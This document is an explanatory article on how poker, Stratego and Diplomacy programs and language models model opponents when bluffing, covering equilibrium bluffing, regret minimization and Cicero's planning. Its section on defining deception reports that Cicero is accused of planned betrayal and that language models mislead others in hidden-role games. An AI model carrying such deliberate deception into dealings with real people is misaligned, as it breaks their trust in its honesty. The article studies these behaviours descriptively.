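# What game-playing AI models about its opponents when it deceives: intentions, beliefs or emotions

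## What a game player can know about an opponent

Many games reward players for misleading one another. Poker players bet heavily on weak cards, Diplomacy players promise support that they then withhold, and Werewolf players lie about which side they are on. Computer programs now do all of these things, in some cases better than strong human players. To deceive a particular opponent, a player may use an opponent model, which is any representation that helps predict that opponent. It can be as simple as a count of past folds or as detailed as an account of what the opponent believes and fears. Researchers disagree about how detailed the model must be for a player to deceive well. The answer also matters outside games, because a program that misleads people by counting their bets has a different ability from one that works out what they believe or feel.

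### One bluff and five routes to it

In 2003 the last two players in the main event of the World Series of Poker were Chris Moneymaker, an accountant, and Sam Farha, an experienced professional. The game was no-limit Texas hold'em. Each player gets two private cards and combines them with up to five shared cards, which the dealer turns up in stages, first three, then one, then one more. Players bet before the first shared cards appear and again after each stage. A player can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise by any amount up to all the chips in front of him. If all but one player fold, the remaining player wins the pot. Otherwise, the best five-card hand wins.

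Moneymaker held the king of spades and the seven of hearts, and Farha held the queen of spades and the nine of hearts, according to Card Player, a poker magazine. After four shared cards (the nine, eight and six of spades and the two of diamonds), Farha had a pair of nines. Moneymaker had nothing yet, but another spade would have given him a flush, and a five or a ten would have given him a straight. Farha bet 300,000 chips into a pot of 210,000, Moneymaker raised to 800,000 and Farha called, according to another Card Player article. The last card, a three, helped neither man. Farha checked (declined to bet), and Moneymaker bet all his chips with nothing better than a king. Farha guessed correctly, saying "You must have missed your flush draw, huh?" (CNN, 2021), but he still folded.

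Whether Moneymaker's bluff was profitable on average depended on how likely his opponent was to fold. Suppose that the pot holds *P* chips, the bluffer bets *B*, and the opponent folds with probability *f*. A bluff with a hopeless hand gains *P* after a fold and loses *B* after a call, so it is profitable on average when *fP* > (1 − *f*)*B*, or *f* > *B*/(*P* + *B*). Moneymaker's pot held about 1.8 million chips before the last bet. A bet of that size is profitable if the opponent folds more than half the time, and a bet of half that size is profitable if he folds more than a third of the time. A bluffer who wants to profit from a particular opponent therefore needs some estimate of *f*, which can come from at least five kinds of information.

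| What the player models | How it leads to "he will fold" |
|---|---|
| Hidden cards or role | His betting fits one pair at best, and one pair is too weak to call a bet this large. |
| Action frequencies | He has folded to most large bets on the last card. |
| Plan for this turn | He checked to see the cards cheaply and means to give up if the price rises. |
| Beliefs | He thinks that the raise on the previous card showed a flush or a straight. |
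| Affect (emotional state and its outward signs) | He is tired and afraid of elimination. |

Moneymaker's own explanation, in the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Chris Moneymaker’s bluff one of best poker hands in WSOP history*, used little of this. He thought that Farha had one pair at best and would not call with it. That reasoning requires a guess at the cards and a rule about what people do with such cards. This is his recollection, though, and players do not always describe their own reasoning accurately.

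The five kinds of information can conflict. Card Player reports that Farha checked because he planned to call if Moneymaker bluffed. Somebody who knew that plan at the time, or who knew only Farha's best guess about the cards, would have wrongly predicted a call. According to CNN, Farha folded because a wrong guess would have knocked him out of the tournament. A useful model of his beliefs would have had to include how sure he was and what he stood to lose.

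Albrecht and Stone (2017), in *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents*, describe a model as a function that takes some of the history of play and returns a prediction about the other agent: its next action, its goal, its beliefs or the general type of player it is. A poker program can represent its guess about an opponent's hidden cards as a range, a probability distribution over the cards the opponent may hold. It can also use the frequencies of the opponent's actions to estimate their policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The oldest method, fictitious play, averages the opponent's past actions. Plan-recognition programs infer the goal behind a series of actions, but Albrecht and Stone note that most of them assume the opponent does not know it is being watched. That assumption does not hold in poker. None of the seven main families of method in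 their survey specifically targets emotional state, though a programmer could train a classifier to predict it.

### Beliefs about beliefs

The most ambitious sort of opponent model is called a theory of mind, a term that comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because whoever infers them can use them to predict behaviour. For a game player, theory of mind is the ability to infer another agent's beliefs, goals and intentions and use them to predict or influence that agent.

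The standard test of theory of mind is the false-belief task. A child hears a story in which a character puts some chocolate in a cupboard and leaves the room, and someone else moves it to a drawer. The child is then asked where the character will look for the chocolate. The right answer is the cupboard, but a child who answers from her own knowledge will say the drawer. The character's belief has to be false because otherwise the child could answer correctly just by knowing where the chocolate is. Researchers now give similar stories to language models, and *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) points out that small changes to a story can alter the results.

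A first-order belief is what a player believes about the game, such as who holds which card or role. A second-order belief is what a player thinks another player believes. Moneymaker, for instance, may have thought that Farha feared a flush. Xie and colleagues study such beliefs with a simplified game of hide-and-seek in which both players simultaneously choose one of two actions. The seeker wins a point for matching the hider's choice and loses one for missing, and the hider's score is the reverse.

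If the seeker has mostly gone left, a hider of order zero learns only this tendency, expects left again and hides on the right. A seeker of order one models the hider as order zero, works out that the hider expects left, and goes right. A hider of order two foresees that and hides on the left. These orders are numbered one lower than orders of belief, so a player of order one already holds second-order beliefs. In principle the reasoning could continue indefinitely, but people tire of it quickly. Premack and Woodruff put the human limit at about four steps of embedding, such as "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win".

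### Habit or inference

A correct prediction does not show how the player arrived at it. Premack and Woodruff faced this problem when they showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, videotapes of a human actor trying to reach bananas, and then offered her two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on one problem. Premack and Woodruff thought she saw an actor who wanted the bananas and knew how to get them. They conceded that she might instead have picked the picture that completed a familiar sequence, since she had spent her life reaching for things. Or she might have chosen what she would do in the actor's place, which requires a view of the actor's purpose but not of what he knows.

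Twenty years later, Heyes (1998) judged in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates* that research on apes had made no substantial progress on the question. In *Chimpanzee minds*, Povinelli and Vonk suggested that humans and chimpanzees share an old ability to generalise about behaviour, and that humans later added a second system that describes the same behaviour in terms of mental states. If so, the two species could act in very similar ways even though only humans think about minds.

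The same doubt applies to a poker player who expects a fold. He may have noticed that people with one pair tend to fold to a large last bet, or he may have inferred that this opponent thinks he is beaten. One can separate the two explanations by changing what the opponent knows while keeping his past behavior the same. Suppose Farha had glimpsed Moneymaker's cards. A bluffer who relied on how often people fold would still have bet, while one who tracked beliefs would have stopped.

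Even this test is not conclusive, because a long enough record might include opponents who had peeked. But such records grow fast. Albrecht and Stone note that if a model bases its predictions on the last *n* observations, and each can take *m* values, it may have to store *m*<sup>*n*</sup> separate distributions. With three possible actions and a memory of ten moves, that is 59,049. A single estimate of how strong the opponent thinks the player is could replace many of these distributions and carry over to new situations. The practical reasons for modelling beliefs are therefore efficiency and transfer, and a player in a familiar situation may do just as well without modelling them. Premack and Woodruff did not treat habit and theory as mutually exclusive.

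### What counts as deception

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in their survey *AI Deception*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than the truth. Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in a later survey also called *AI Deception*, give a similar definition in terms of signals. A sender emits a signal, the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's own and acts reasonably on it, and the action benefits or could benefit the sender. Both definitions are functional, meaning they describe what the behaviour does without referring to the deceiver's intentions.

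Philosophers have usually defined deception more strictly. In the traditional definition given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*, deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. This excludes honest mistakes and accidental misunderstandings.

A poker program that bluffs people into folding deceives them in the functional sense, which is why Park and colleagues list Pluribus, a program from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University. It deceives in the strict sense only if it represents the opponent's belief and aims to make that belief false. Meta's Diplomacy program Cicero is harder to classify. Park and colleagues accuse it of planned betrayal, but one of its developers said that it never intentionally backstabs. A broken commitment, a stated plan that the speaker does not carry out, cannot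 settle the matter alone, since the speaker may have meant the promise when making it. Language models that deny being the killer in a hidden-role game deceive in the functional sense when their denials regularly mislead others to the model's advantage. Their written reasoning sometimes appears to show an intention to mislead, but Chen and colleagues are uncertain whether such text amounts to a real intention.

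Whether a program intends to deceive depends partly on what counts as an intention. Park and colleagues lean towards the view that a system has beliefs and goals if these explain its behaviour well, and on that view the strict definition covers many more programs. It covers fewer for philosophers who require a particular kind of internal representation. Some apparent bluffs may also be errors. According to TechPlugged's news report *OpenAI’s o3 beats Google, Meta, and Grok in an all-AI poker tournament*, most bluffing attempts in that tournament between language models came from misjudged hands. The report is weak evidence, but such errors are possible, and a win rate would not reveal them.

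Farha's fold is an awkward case for either definition, because deceiving someone requires success and Farha had guessed the truth. At most, Moneymaker's bet kept Farha doubting his guess, and Moneymaker knew that doubt was baseless. The bluff was therefore a deception only if a misplaced probability, and not just an outright mistake, counts as a false belief.

### What each game lets players see and say

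A poker program usually receives only the cards and the betting record, so it must infer everything about its opponent from those, without the faces, voices and pauses that players can observe at a real table. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), a Google DeepMind announcement of new tests for language models, says that a model playing two-handed poker must infer its opponent's cards and adapt to its opponent's style. These correspond to the first two rows of the table above, hidden cards and action frequencies.

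Diplomacy adds private messages between players. Each of the seven commands a European power on a map of Europe before the First World War. Every turn they negotiate, mostly in pairs, then write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. The game has no dice, and an attack on an equal force fails without support, so players need their neighbours' help, but no rule obliges anyone to keep a promise. The first to hold 18 of the 34 supply centres wins. Messages are largely about plans, and a player can check them against the moves a few minutes later.

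Werewolf and Avalon are social deduction games, in which some players hide their roles and the rest try to identify them through votes and public talk. In Werewolf, a few werewolves, who know one another, kill a villager each night, and by day all the survivors argue and vote to remove a suspect. Kelly reports that strong language models catch inconsistencies between a player's claims and votes.

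Avalon replaces the killings with missions. A leader proposes a team, everyone votes openly on it, and the team's members secretly choose whether the mission succeeds or fails. Three successes win the game for the good side, unless the evil side can then name Merlin, a good player who has known most or all of the evil players from the start. Merlin has to guide his side without seeming to know too much, so the good side has to conceal things too. In both games, a player's fate depends on what the others believe about him. In a text-only version, emotion shows only through word choice, if at all.

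### Four views of what deception depends on

The minimal view is that bluffing needs no model of a mind. A poker program can play its part of an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Such a strategy includes bluffs, and the program can make them without knowing anything about its opponent. Defenders of this view can grant that a program earns more against weak players through exploitative play, which departs from equilibrium to profit from an opponent's observed tendencies.

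A rival view, for which Cicero is the main evidence, is that a player in a negotiation game must predict what others will do but does not need to model their beliefs. Researchers who build recursive belief models, in which players reason about one another's reasoning, reply that a lie works by changing a belief, so a good liar has to keep track of that belief. A final view is that a player who reads fear or confidence gains an advantage that cards, moves and words do not provide.

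All four views can account for Moneymaker's bluff, but they differ on what happens when a player loses part of its opponent model. If the minimal view is right, a poker program with no such model should still bluff well. If deception rests on beliefs, a player that cannot track beliefs should do worst against an opponent who has just learned something his past behaviour does not reflect.

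## The view that bluffing needs no model of a mind: poker programs

Tuomas Sandholm, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, led the work on two of the strongest poker programs, Libratus and Pluribus. He thinks people are wrong to treat bluffing as psychology. "Bluffing is a mathematical phenomenon that automatically emerges in the output of these algorithms," he told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Michael Bowling of the University of Alberta, whose group built the rival program DeepStack, admitted in the same article that the game "feels deeply psychological". Yet the most successful no-limit programs do not explicitly model their opponents. In two-player poker, one side's loss is the other's gain, so Bowling saw no need to understand an opponent's errors: "if they make mistakes, then what do I care?"

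The idea that bluffing needs no model of a mind is older than poker programs. Émile Borel and John von Neumann, who founded game theory, both looked for a mathematical reason to bluff (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*). Even a game small enough to solve by hand provides one.

### A bluff worked out by hand

Two players compete for a pot of 1 chip. The bettor is equally likely to hold a winning or a losing hand, and only the bettor knows which. The bettor can check, in which case the stronger hand takes the pot, or bet 1 chip, in which case the opponent calls or folds.

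If the bettor never bluffs, an opponent who notices will fold to every bet. The bettor then collects 1 chip with each winning hand and nothing with each losing one, an average of 0.5 chips per hand.

Now suppose the bettor bets every winning hand and bluffs with a fraction *b* of the losing ones. A call wins 2 chips from a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses 1 chip to a winning hand. There are *b* bluffs for every winning hand, so calling breaks even when 2*b* = 1. The bettor should bluff with half of the losing hands, which makes one bet in three a bluff. The opponent should call half the time, the rate at which a pot-sized bluff breaks even under the rule for Moneymaker's bluff.

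These rates are an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing their own rate alone. The opponent calls half of the bets, so a winning hand now earns 1.5 chips on average and a losing hand earns nothing. The bluffs make no money themselves, but they raise the bettor's average from 0.5 to 0.75 by forcing the opponent to call some of the winning hands.

The table gives the bettor's average earnings for three bluffing habits against four kinds of opponent.

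| Losing hands bluffed | Opponent never calls | Calls 30% | Calls 50% | Always calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Half (equilibrium) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| All | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The equilibrium bettor earns 0.75 against everybody, so it doesn't need to know anything about the opponent. But against someone who calls only 30% of bets, a bettor who always bluffs earns 0.85. To find this extra profit, the bettor only has to count calls and folds. It doesn't need to know whether the opponent is frightened, short of money or bad at arithmetic. But if the opponent starts to call every bet, the constant bluffer's earnings drop to 0.5.

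### How self-play produces bluffs

Real poker is far too big to solve with this kind of algebra. Bowling and colleagues count about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> decision points in two-player hold'em with fixed bet sizes, and *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) puts the no-limit game above 10<sup>160</sup>. Programs approximate the equilibrium with counterfactual regret minimization, in which a program plays against itself and tallies what it would have gained by acting differently. *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) describes the version used for Pluribus as follows.

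1. The program starts with a strategy that picks actions at random.
2. It deals a hand and plays every seat with the current strategies.
3. It chooses one player, goes back through that player's decisions and works out what each alternative action would have earned. It can do this because it knows the strategy in every seat.
4. For each action, it adds the difference between what the action would have earned and what the player did earn to a running total, the action's counterfactual regret.
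5. It makes actions with higher regret more likely in the next round.
6. It repeats the process many times, taking each player in turn.

A common rule for the fifth step is regret matching. The program plays only actions with positive total regret, each with a probability proportional to that total. If no total is positive, it chooses at random.

The small game above shows how a program that only adds up chips comes to bluff. In the first round both players act at random, so bets come from losing hands as often as from winning ones, and the opponent's tally favours calling. In the second round he calls every bet, so bluffs lose chips, and by the third the bettor has stopped bluffing. The opponent's calls now lose every time, so his tally begins to favour folding. As he folds more often, the bettor's regret for not bluffing builds up until the bluffs return. The strategies keep swinging, but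 their averages over all rounds settle at the equilibrium, where the bettor bluffs with half of the losing hands and the opponent calls half of the bets.

In any two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the average strategy converges to an equilibrium in this way. Bowling and colleagues used a faster variant to solve two-player hold'em with fixed bets. They counted the game as solved only if somebody who played the perfect counter-strategy for 12 hours a day over 70 years, at 200 hands an hour, would still not have enough evidence to tell the program's strategy from an exact equilibrium.

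### Pluribus and Libratus

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit hold'em. It learned by playing against copies of itself, without data from human games. To make the game manageable, Brown and Sandholm had it treat similar hands as identical and consider at most 14 bet sizes at a time. Eight days of self-play on one large server gave it a rough strategy for the whole game, called the blueprint. Pluribus follows the blueprint in the first round of betting and afterwards searches for a better strategy for its current situation.

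The search looks only a few moves ahead, so it needs some assumption about what happens later. Brown and Sandholm explain the difficulty with rock-paper-scissors. A player who assumes that the opponent will always choose evenly among the three sees no harm in playing rock every time, because every choice then has the same value. A real opponent would switch to paper. To avoid this problem, Pluribus lets every player at the end of its search choose among four ways of continuing: the blueprint and three versions of it that lean towards folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced plan does badly against at least one of these, so the search favours balanced plans. Pluribus gives everyone at the table the same four continuations and doesn't use a player's past hands to predict which one they will choose, even though the four somewhat resemble a list of opponent types.

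Pluribus also hides its own hand. It works out what it would do with every hand it could hold, balancing bets and checks across all of them, then looks up the action for the cards it has. Its strategy does not change with its opponents' tendencies. Darren Elias, one of the professionals who lost to it, said that its main strength was randomising accurately and consistently, and that most people cannot do this (Maderer and Alvino Young, 2019, *Carnegie Mellon and Facebook AI Beats Professionals in Six-Player Poker*).

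Poker players measure results in big blinds per hundred hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and a win rate of about 5 is good for a professional. Brown and Sandholm seated one copy of Pluribus with five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than a million dollars. Over 10,000 hands, Pluribus won 4.8 big blinds per hundred after a statistical correction for luck, with a standard error of 2.5. The one-tailed *p*-value was 0.028, so a two-tailed test would have narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In a second experiment, Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus, which won 3.2 per hundred with a standard error of 1.5. Together, the two experiments are fairly strong evidence that Pluribus was the better player, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

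Unlike Pluribus, the professionals could follow each opponent's habits throughout the experiment, because the human players kept fixed aliases. They could also study how Pluribus played. If winning at this level required modelling particular opponents, the professionals should have won.

Libratus, the two-player program that preceded Pluribus, did use its opponents' play, but to find gaps in its own strategy. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals and won 14.7 big blinds per hundred hands. *Carnegie Mellon Reveals Inner Workings of Victorious AI* (Spice, 2017) describes its three modules. One computed a blueprint strategy, and another solved the later part of each hand in finer detail as it arose. The third, the self-improver, used the sizes of the humans' bets to find gaps in the blueprint. For example, if Libratus had prepared for bets of half the pot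 and the full pot, but the professionals kept betting three quarters, the self-improver could add that branch to the game, compute a strategy for it and put the result into the blueprint.

Sandholm contrasted this with the usual approach, in which a program looks for an opponent's mistakes to exploit. The record of bet sizes showed where Libratus's opponents were probing, so it helped to predict them in a limited sense. But Libratus used the record only to choose which parts of its own strategy to repair. It computed the repairs with the same methods as before, without assuming that the four players had any particular weakness.

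### What the programs take in

A poker program receives only the cards, the bets, the order of play, and the sizes of the pot and each player's stack. It receives nothing about players' faces or voices. DeepStack's neural network, for example, takes the pot size, the shared cards and each player's range. DeepStack's opponents played through an online interface, and Elias and Ferguson played Pluribus from home. Libratus's opponents played in a casino in Pittsburgh, but the program's three modules use only cards and bets.

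Even online, the programs could in principle have used timing, since a long pause may mean a hard decision. In the supplement to their paper, Brown and Sandholm report that Elias and Ferguson could take as long as they liked and knew that Pluribus would not change its strategy in response to their timing. These programs therefore beat professionals without using physical tells, although their success does not show whether such tells would have helped.

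### Is a range a belief?

One objection to this view is that a good poker program does represent what players think, but as numbers. Moravčík and colleagues describe poker as a problem of recursive reasoning, in which what an opponent's bet reveals depends on what the opponent knows about the program's hand, which depends on what the program's own bets have revealed. Von Neumann similarly described real life as "asking yourself what is the other man going to think I mean to do". DeepStack estimates the value of a situation from both players' ranges, so it seems to need a model of beliefs.

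A range, however, is a set of probabilities for cards, calculated by applying Bayes' rule to a strategy. In the small game, the bettor bets all winning hands and half of the losing ones, so after a bet the chance of a winning hand is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. This assumes the bettor follows the equilibrium. If the bettor always bluffs, the true chance is one half, but a program that relies on the assumed strategy will still use two thirds.

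DeepStack goes further than this and never tracks its actual opponent's range. It stores its own range, which it updates using its own strategy, and an upper limit on how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand he might hold. Whenever it has to act, it uses these to solve the next part of the game afresh. It changes neither when the opponent acts. The only opponent range it uses is one it generates during the calculation, from the strategies it is trying out for both sides.

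Moravčík and colleagues proved that this is enough to approximate an equilibrium. If the network's errors stay below *ε* and the program runs *T* rounds of regret minimization, a perfect opponent can gain less than *k*<sub>1</sub>*ε* + *k*<sub>2</sub>/√*T*, where *k*<sub>1</sub> and *k*<sub>2</sub> are constants that depend on the game. DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes to play at human speed, so the guarantee does not apply to it. It still won an estimated 48.6 big blinds per hundred hands against 33 self-described professionals over 44,852 hands. Only 11 of them finished the 3,000 hands they were asked to play, and Spice's article for Carnegie Mellon did not count the 33 as top players, so the result is weaker evidence about play against the best humans than the Libratus match.

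The range these programs keep for their own hand is the closest they come to a belief about a belief. It gives the probabilities that an observer who knew the program's strategy exactly would assign to its cards after watching the betting. No human opponent knows the strategy exactly, and DeepStack keeps the same range for itself whether it faces a champion or a beginner.

In the small game, an opponent who had glimpsed the bettor's cards, as in the earlier case, would call every bluff and fold to every winning hand. The equilibrium bettor would then earn 1 chip with winning hands and lose 1 chip on half of the losing hands, an average of 0.25, whereas never bluffing would earn 0.5. The guarantee of 0.75 covers only opponents who cannot see the cards. A bettor who looked only at how often this opponent calls would do even worse. The opponent calls one bet in three, so the bettor would decide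 that the opponent folds too often, bluff with every losing hand and earn nothing on average. A bettor who recorded the results of bluffs separately would learn to stop bluffing, but only after losing some chips.

So the minimal view holds for the ordinary game, in that the programs can bluff without representing what their actual opponent knows or thinks. They do model a player, because they work out how a capable opponent with ordinary information could respond to them. They don't need to model the actual opponent's mind because the rules fix what each player can see, and because the best reply to an unknown opponent is also a safe one.

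This safety is mathematically guaranteed only with two players. With three or more, each player can choose an equilibrium strategy and the combination may still not be an equilibrium. Bowling told Communications of the ACM that even in three-player hold'em, understanding the other players' goals becomes important. Pluribus has since beaten strong players at a table of six without understanding their goals, but no theorem explains why it works.

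### Profiting from a particular opponent

Sandholm conceded that a program that ignores its opponents may not win as much as possible from weak ones. In the table above, an opponent who calls 30% of bets is making a mistake, but the equilibrium bettor earns 0.75 from him, the same as from anyone else. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) calls this a frequency mistake, which means taking an action that an equilibrium player might take, but too often or too rarely. It distinguishes these mistakes, which lose no money against an equilibrium strategy, from expected-value mistakes, which do. For instance, a bettor in the small game who checks a winning hand gets 1 chip when a bet would have earned 1.5 on average. Equilibrium programs have beaten professionals by profiting from expected-value mistakes.

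To profit from frequency mistakes, a program has to learn how its opponent plays. In *Bayes' Bluff*, Southey, Bowling and colleagues (2012) describe a program that starts with a prior probability for each strategy the opponent might have, updates these probabilities as it observes the opponent's play, and uses them to choose its response. In the small game, the bettor might begin with a weak prior, equivalent to having seen one call and one fold. After seeing 3 calls in 10 bets, the bettor would estimate the calling rate at (3 + 1) / (10 + 2), or one third, and bluff every time. Southey and colleagues used priors of this kind, called Dirichlet priors, for a reduced version of poker and a more informed prior for full Texas hold'em. In real poker, players who fold usually do not show their cards, so the program has to consider every hand that could have led to the same betting.

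Brown and Sandholm left such modelling out of Pluribus for two reasons. One is that it takes many hands. Even in the small game, a player who calls each bet with a probability of one half will call three or fewer of ten bets about 17% of the time, so ten observations cannot reliably identify a timid opponent. In hold'em the observations are spread over a huge number of situations, and Brown and Sandholm judged that outside small games existing methods needed too many samples to compete with people.

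Their other reason was that a player who departs from equilibrium can be exploited in turn. Suppose the bettor in the small game bluffs with 60% of losing hands instead of 50%. Against the opponent who calls 30% of bets, average earnings rise from 0.75 to 0.77. If the opponent switches to calling every bet, earnings fall to 0.70. The bettor therefore risks 2.5 chips for each extra chip of profit, without knowing when the opponent will switch.

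*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) studied strategies for repeated games that exploit an opponent only within an explicit allowance for safety, which depends on the opponent model and on the match so far. Such a program could, for example, bluff more often only while its possible losses stayed below a set limit.

Researchers have returned to the problem in 2026, mostly in very small games. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) presents an agent that reads the history of many hands and learns to exploit weak play in Kuhn poker and Leduc hold'em. *StratFormer* (2026) also uses Leduc, training first on the equilibrium strategy, and repeats the familiar warning that a best response to an opponent model can be highly exploitable if the model is wrong. Kuhn poker has three cards and 12 distinguishable decision situations, while Leduc has six cards and 288.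 Success in these games shows that a program can learn an opponent's habits from play, but not that it could do so quickly enough in no-limit hold'em.

*SAGE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the possible gain. Its language-model agent starts from an equilibrium strategy and adjusts it to an estimate of the opponent's style. Against six fixed styles in Leduc, the agent earned 1.14 chips per game, while a program trained by regret minimization earned 0.91. But against a language model that had only the equilibrium advice, it lost nearly 3 chips per game and won about 8% of 60 games. The experiment shows that an agent can do well against a set of fixed styles and badly against an opponent outside that set, though it does not show that the adjustments caused the loss.

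### Bluffing with hidden pieces

Self-play also produces bluffs in Stratego, a game in which two players each secretly arrange 40 pieces on a board and try to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are, and the higher rank usually wins. There are more than 10<sup>33</sup> possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in hold'em.

The program DeepNash learned Stratego by playing against itself. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes several of its bluffs. In one game it chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a weak piece of rank 2, as if the Scout were its 10. The opponent moved a Spy, which can capture a 10, next to the Scout, and the Scout captured it. In another position DeepNash moved its real 10 so that it looked like a weaker piece, and the opponent attacked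 it with an 8 and lost. The paper explains these moves in terms of what the opponent believed, but that is an observer's description. According to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), DeepNash's network has four outputs: a value for the position, an initial arrangement, a choice of piece and a choice of move. None of them is a guess about the opponent's pieces or beliefs. The network might still represent these things internally, but its designers did not build that in.

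DeepNash reached third place among human players on Gravon, an online Stratego site. Its successor, Ataraxos, went further by explicitly modelling the hidden pieces. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained what they call a belief network to predict the opponent's unseen pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses this network to generate possible boards, plays each candidate move forward on them and shifts its choice towards the moves that turn out best. Ataraxos played better when it did more of this search, so probabilities over hidden pieces do help a program that bluffs.

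These probabilities concern pieces and come from games that Ataraxos played against itself, so they resemble a poker range more than a theory of mind. Because people play differently, Sokota and colleagues made the network somewhat more tolerant of unfamiliar positions, but the search still estimates what would happen if both sides played as Ataraxos does. In a 20-game match against Pim Niemeijer, whom they describe as the most decorated Stratego player ever, Ataraxos won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to find a weakness, which Vincent de Boer, another former world champion, considered a large handicap for Ataraxos. The program also won all four matches against top players of Barrage, a faster variant in which bluffing matters more.

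### Language models against poker solvers

Large language models have learned from strategy books, forums and expert commentary, but so far they play poker worse than the equilibrium programs. This suggests that skill at bluffing does not come mainly from knowing about people. Provost and colleagues had 14 models play 5,000 hands each against GTO Wizard AI, a commercial program that approximates an equilibrium and does not model its opponent. After a correction for luck, the best model, GPT-5.3, lost 16 big blinds per hundred hands, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 20.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 30.8. GPT-4 had lost 136.2, more than it would have lost by folding every hand. The models have improved very quickly, so the newest ones may already play better than these results from March 2026 indicate.

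Some of the errors were elementary. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its own hands, typically by mistaking two cards of different suits for cards of the same suit. Other errors affected bluffing. When its opponent opened the betting, GPT-5.3 re-raised only with its very best cards, so an attentive opponent could take a re-raise as a sign of strength and fold. The player who never bluffs in the small game has the same problem, because the opponent stops calling after noticing the pattern. Provost and colleagues think the models evaluate one hand at a time, without accounting for the other hands that they and their opponents could hold.

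Language models lose less at poker when they have outside help. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) gave models a library of rules written by experienced players, covering about 60 betting patterns and 23 classes of hand, and a program that selected the relevant rules for each decision. GPT-5.5's losses to GTO Wizard AI fell from 13.2 to 5.7 big blinds per hundred hands, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 20.4 to 8.0. The models did not consult a solver during play, but the experts had drawn on equilibrium theory when they wrote the rules. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) lets the model use a solver to choose its actions, which also improves play. The paper finds that the actions of unaided models often depart from their own reasoning.

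Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026), in *Instrumenting Failure*, measured a related gap between stated beliefs and actions in three small open models. At each decision in five simple games, they asked the model for an action and, in a separate request, for its beliefs about what the opponent was hiding. The models put 39% to 53% of their probability on actions that were best given those beliefs, compared with the 36% to 38% expected by chance. The separate requests framed the opponent differently, so the answers may not reflect what guided the action. Still, a model's ability to state a belief about an opponent is poor evidence that it acts on one.

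The comparison with GTO Wizard AI probably makes the models look better than they are. That program never adapts, so it does not exploit frequency mistakes, such as bluffing too rarely. In the small game, a bettor who never bluffs still earns 0.75 against an opponent who keeps calling half the time, and these earnings drop to 0.5 only when the opponent notices. Provost and colleagues hope to add opponent modelling to the benchmark so that it can measure this weakness too.

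## The view that predicting actions is enough: Cicero in Diplomacy

Unlike two-player poker, Diplomacy has no strategy that is safe against every opponent. Players need allies, and a program that has only played against itself may develop habits that human partners don't understand. In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022) found this problem even in games without talk, where a self-play method that was superhuman in two-player versions did badly with several human players. For Cicero, the program they built at Meta, they therefore used data from human games to predict what the other players would do.

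The abstract of the Cicero paper describes the system as "inferring players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations". Both words have narrower meanings inside the system than they would in a theory of mind. An intent is a set of planned orders for the sender and the recipient of a message, and a belief is a probability distribution over the orders that a player may submit. Cicero is therefore the best test of the view that a negotiator needs to predict what others will do but not what they think. How much it proves depends on how much of its success comes from negotiation rather than from moving its pieces well.

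### One turn, step by step

Bakhtin and colleagues give an example in which Cicero plays France and is at war with England. Cicero has just proposed ending the fight, so that England can concentrate on Russia and France on Italy. England agrees to leave the English Channel if the French fleet returns to the North Atlantic.

Cicero first estimates what people usually do after similar conversations. A language model trained on human games takes the board, the recent moves and the messages, and gives a probability for each set of orders a player might submit. This distribution is called the anchor policy. There are too many possible sets of orders to consider them all, so Cicero keeps only the 35 most plausible for each player.

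False messages easily mislead the anchor policy. In one test position, it gave a 94% chance that England would ship an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to ship the army to Belgium instead. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave Belgium an 85% chance. In human games, such thanks usually follow a real agreement, and the model had learned the correlation.

Cicero therefore adds a planning step that adjusts the predictions for what each player stands to gain. In the French example, it predicts an 85% chance that England will leave the Channel. Cicero's best response is to withdraw its fleet and start moving its armies away from the coast. If England had replied that it could not trust France, Cicero would have predicted about a 90% chance of an English attack and attacked Edinburgh. If England had also demanded that France leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero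 would have withdrawn the fleet but kept its armies on the coast, since leaving both places would expose it too much.

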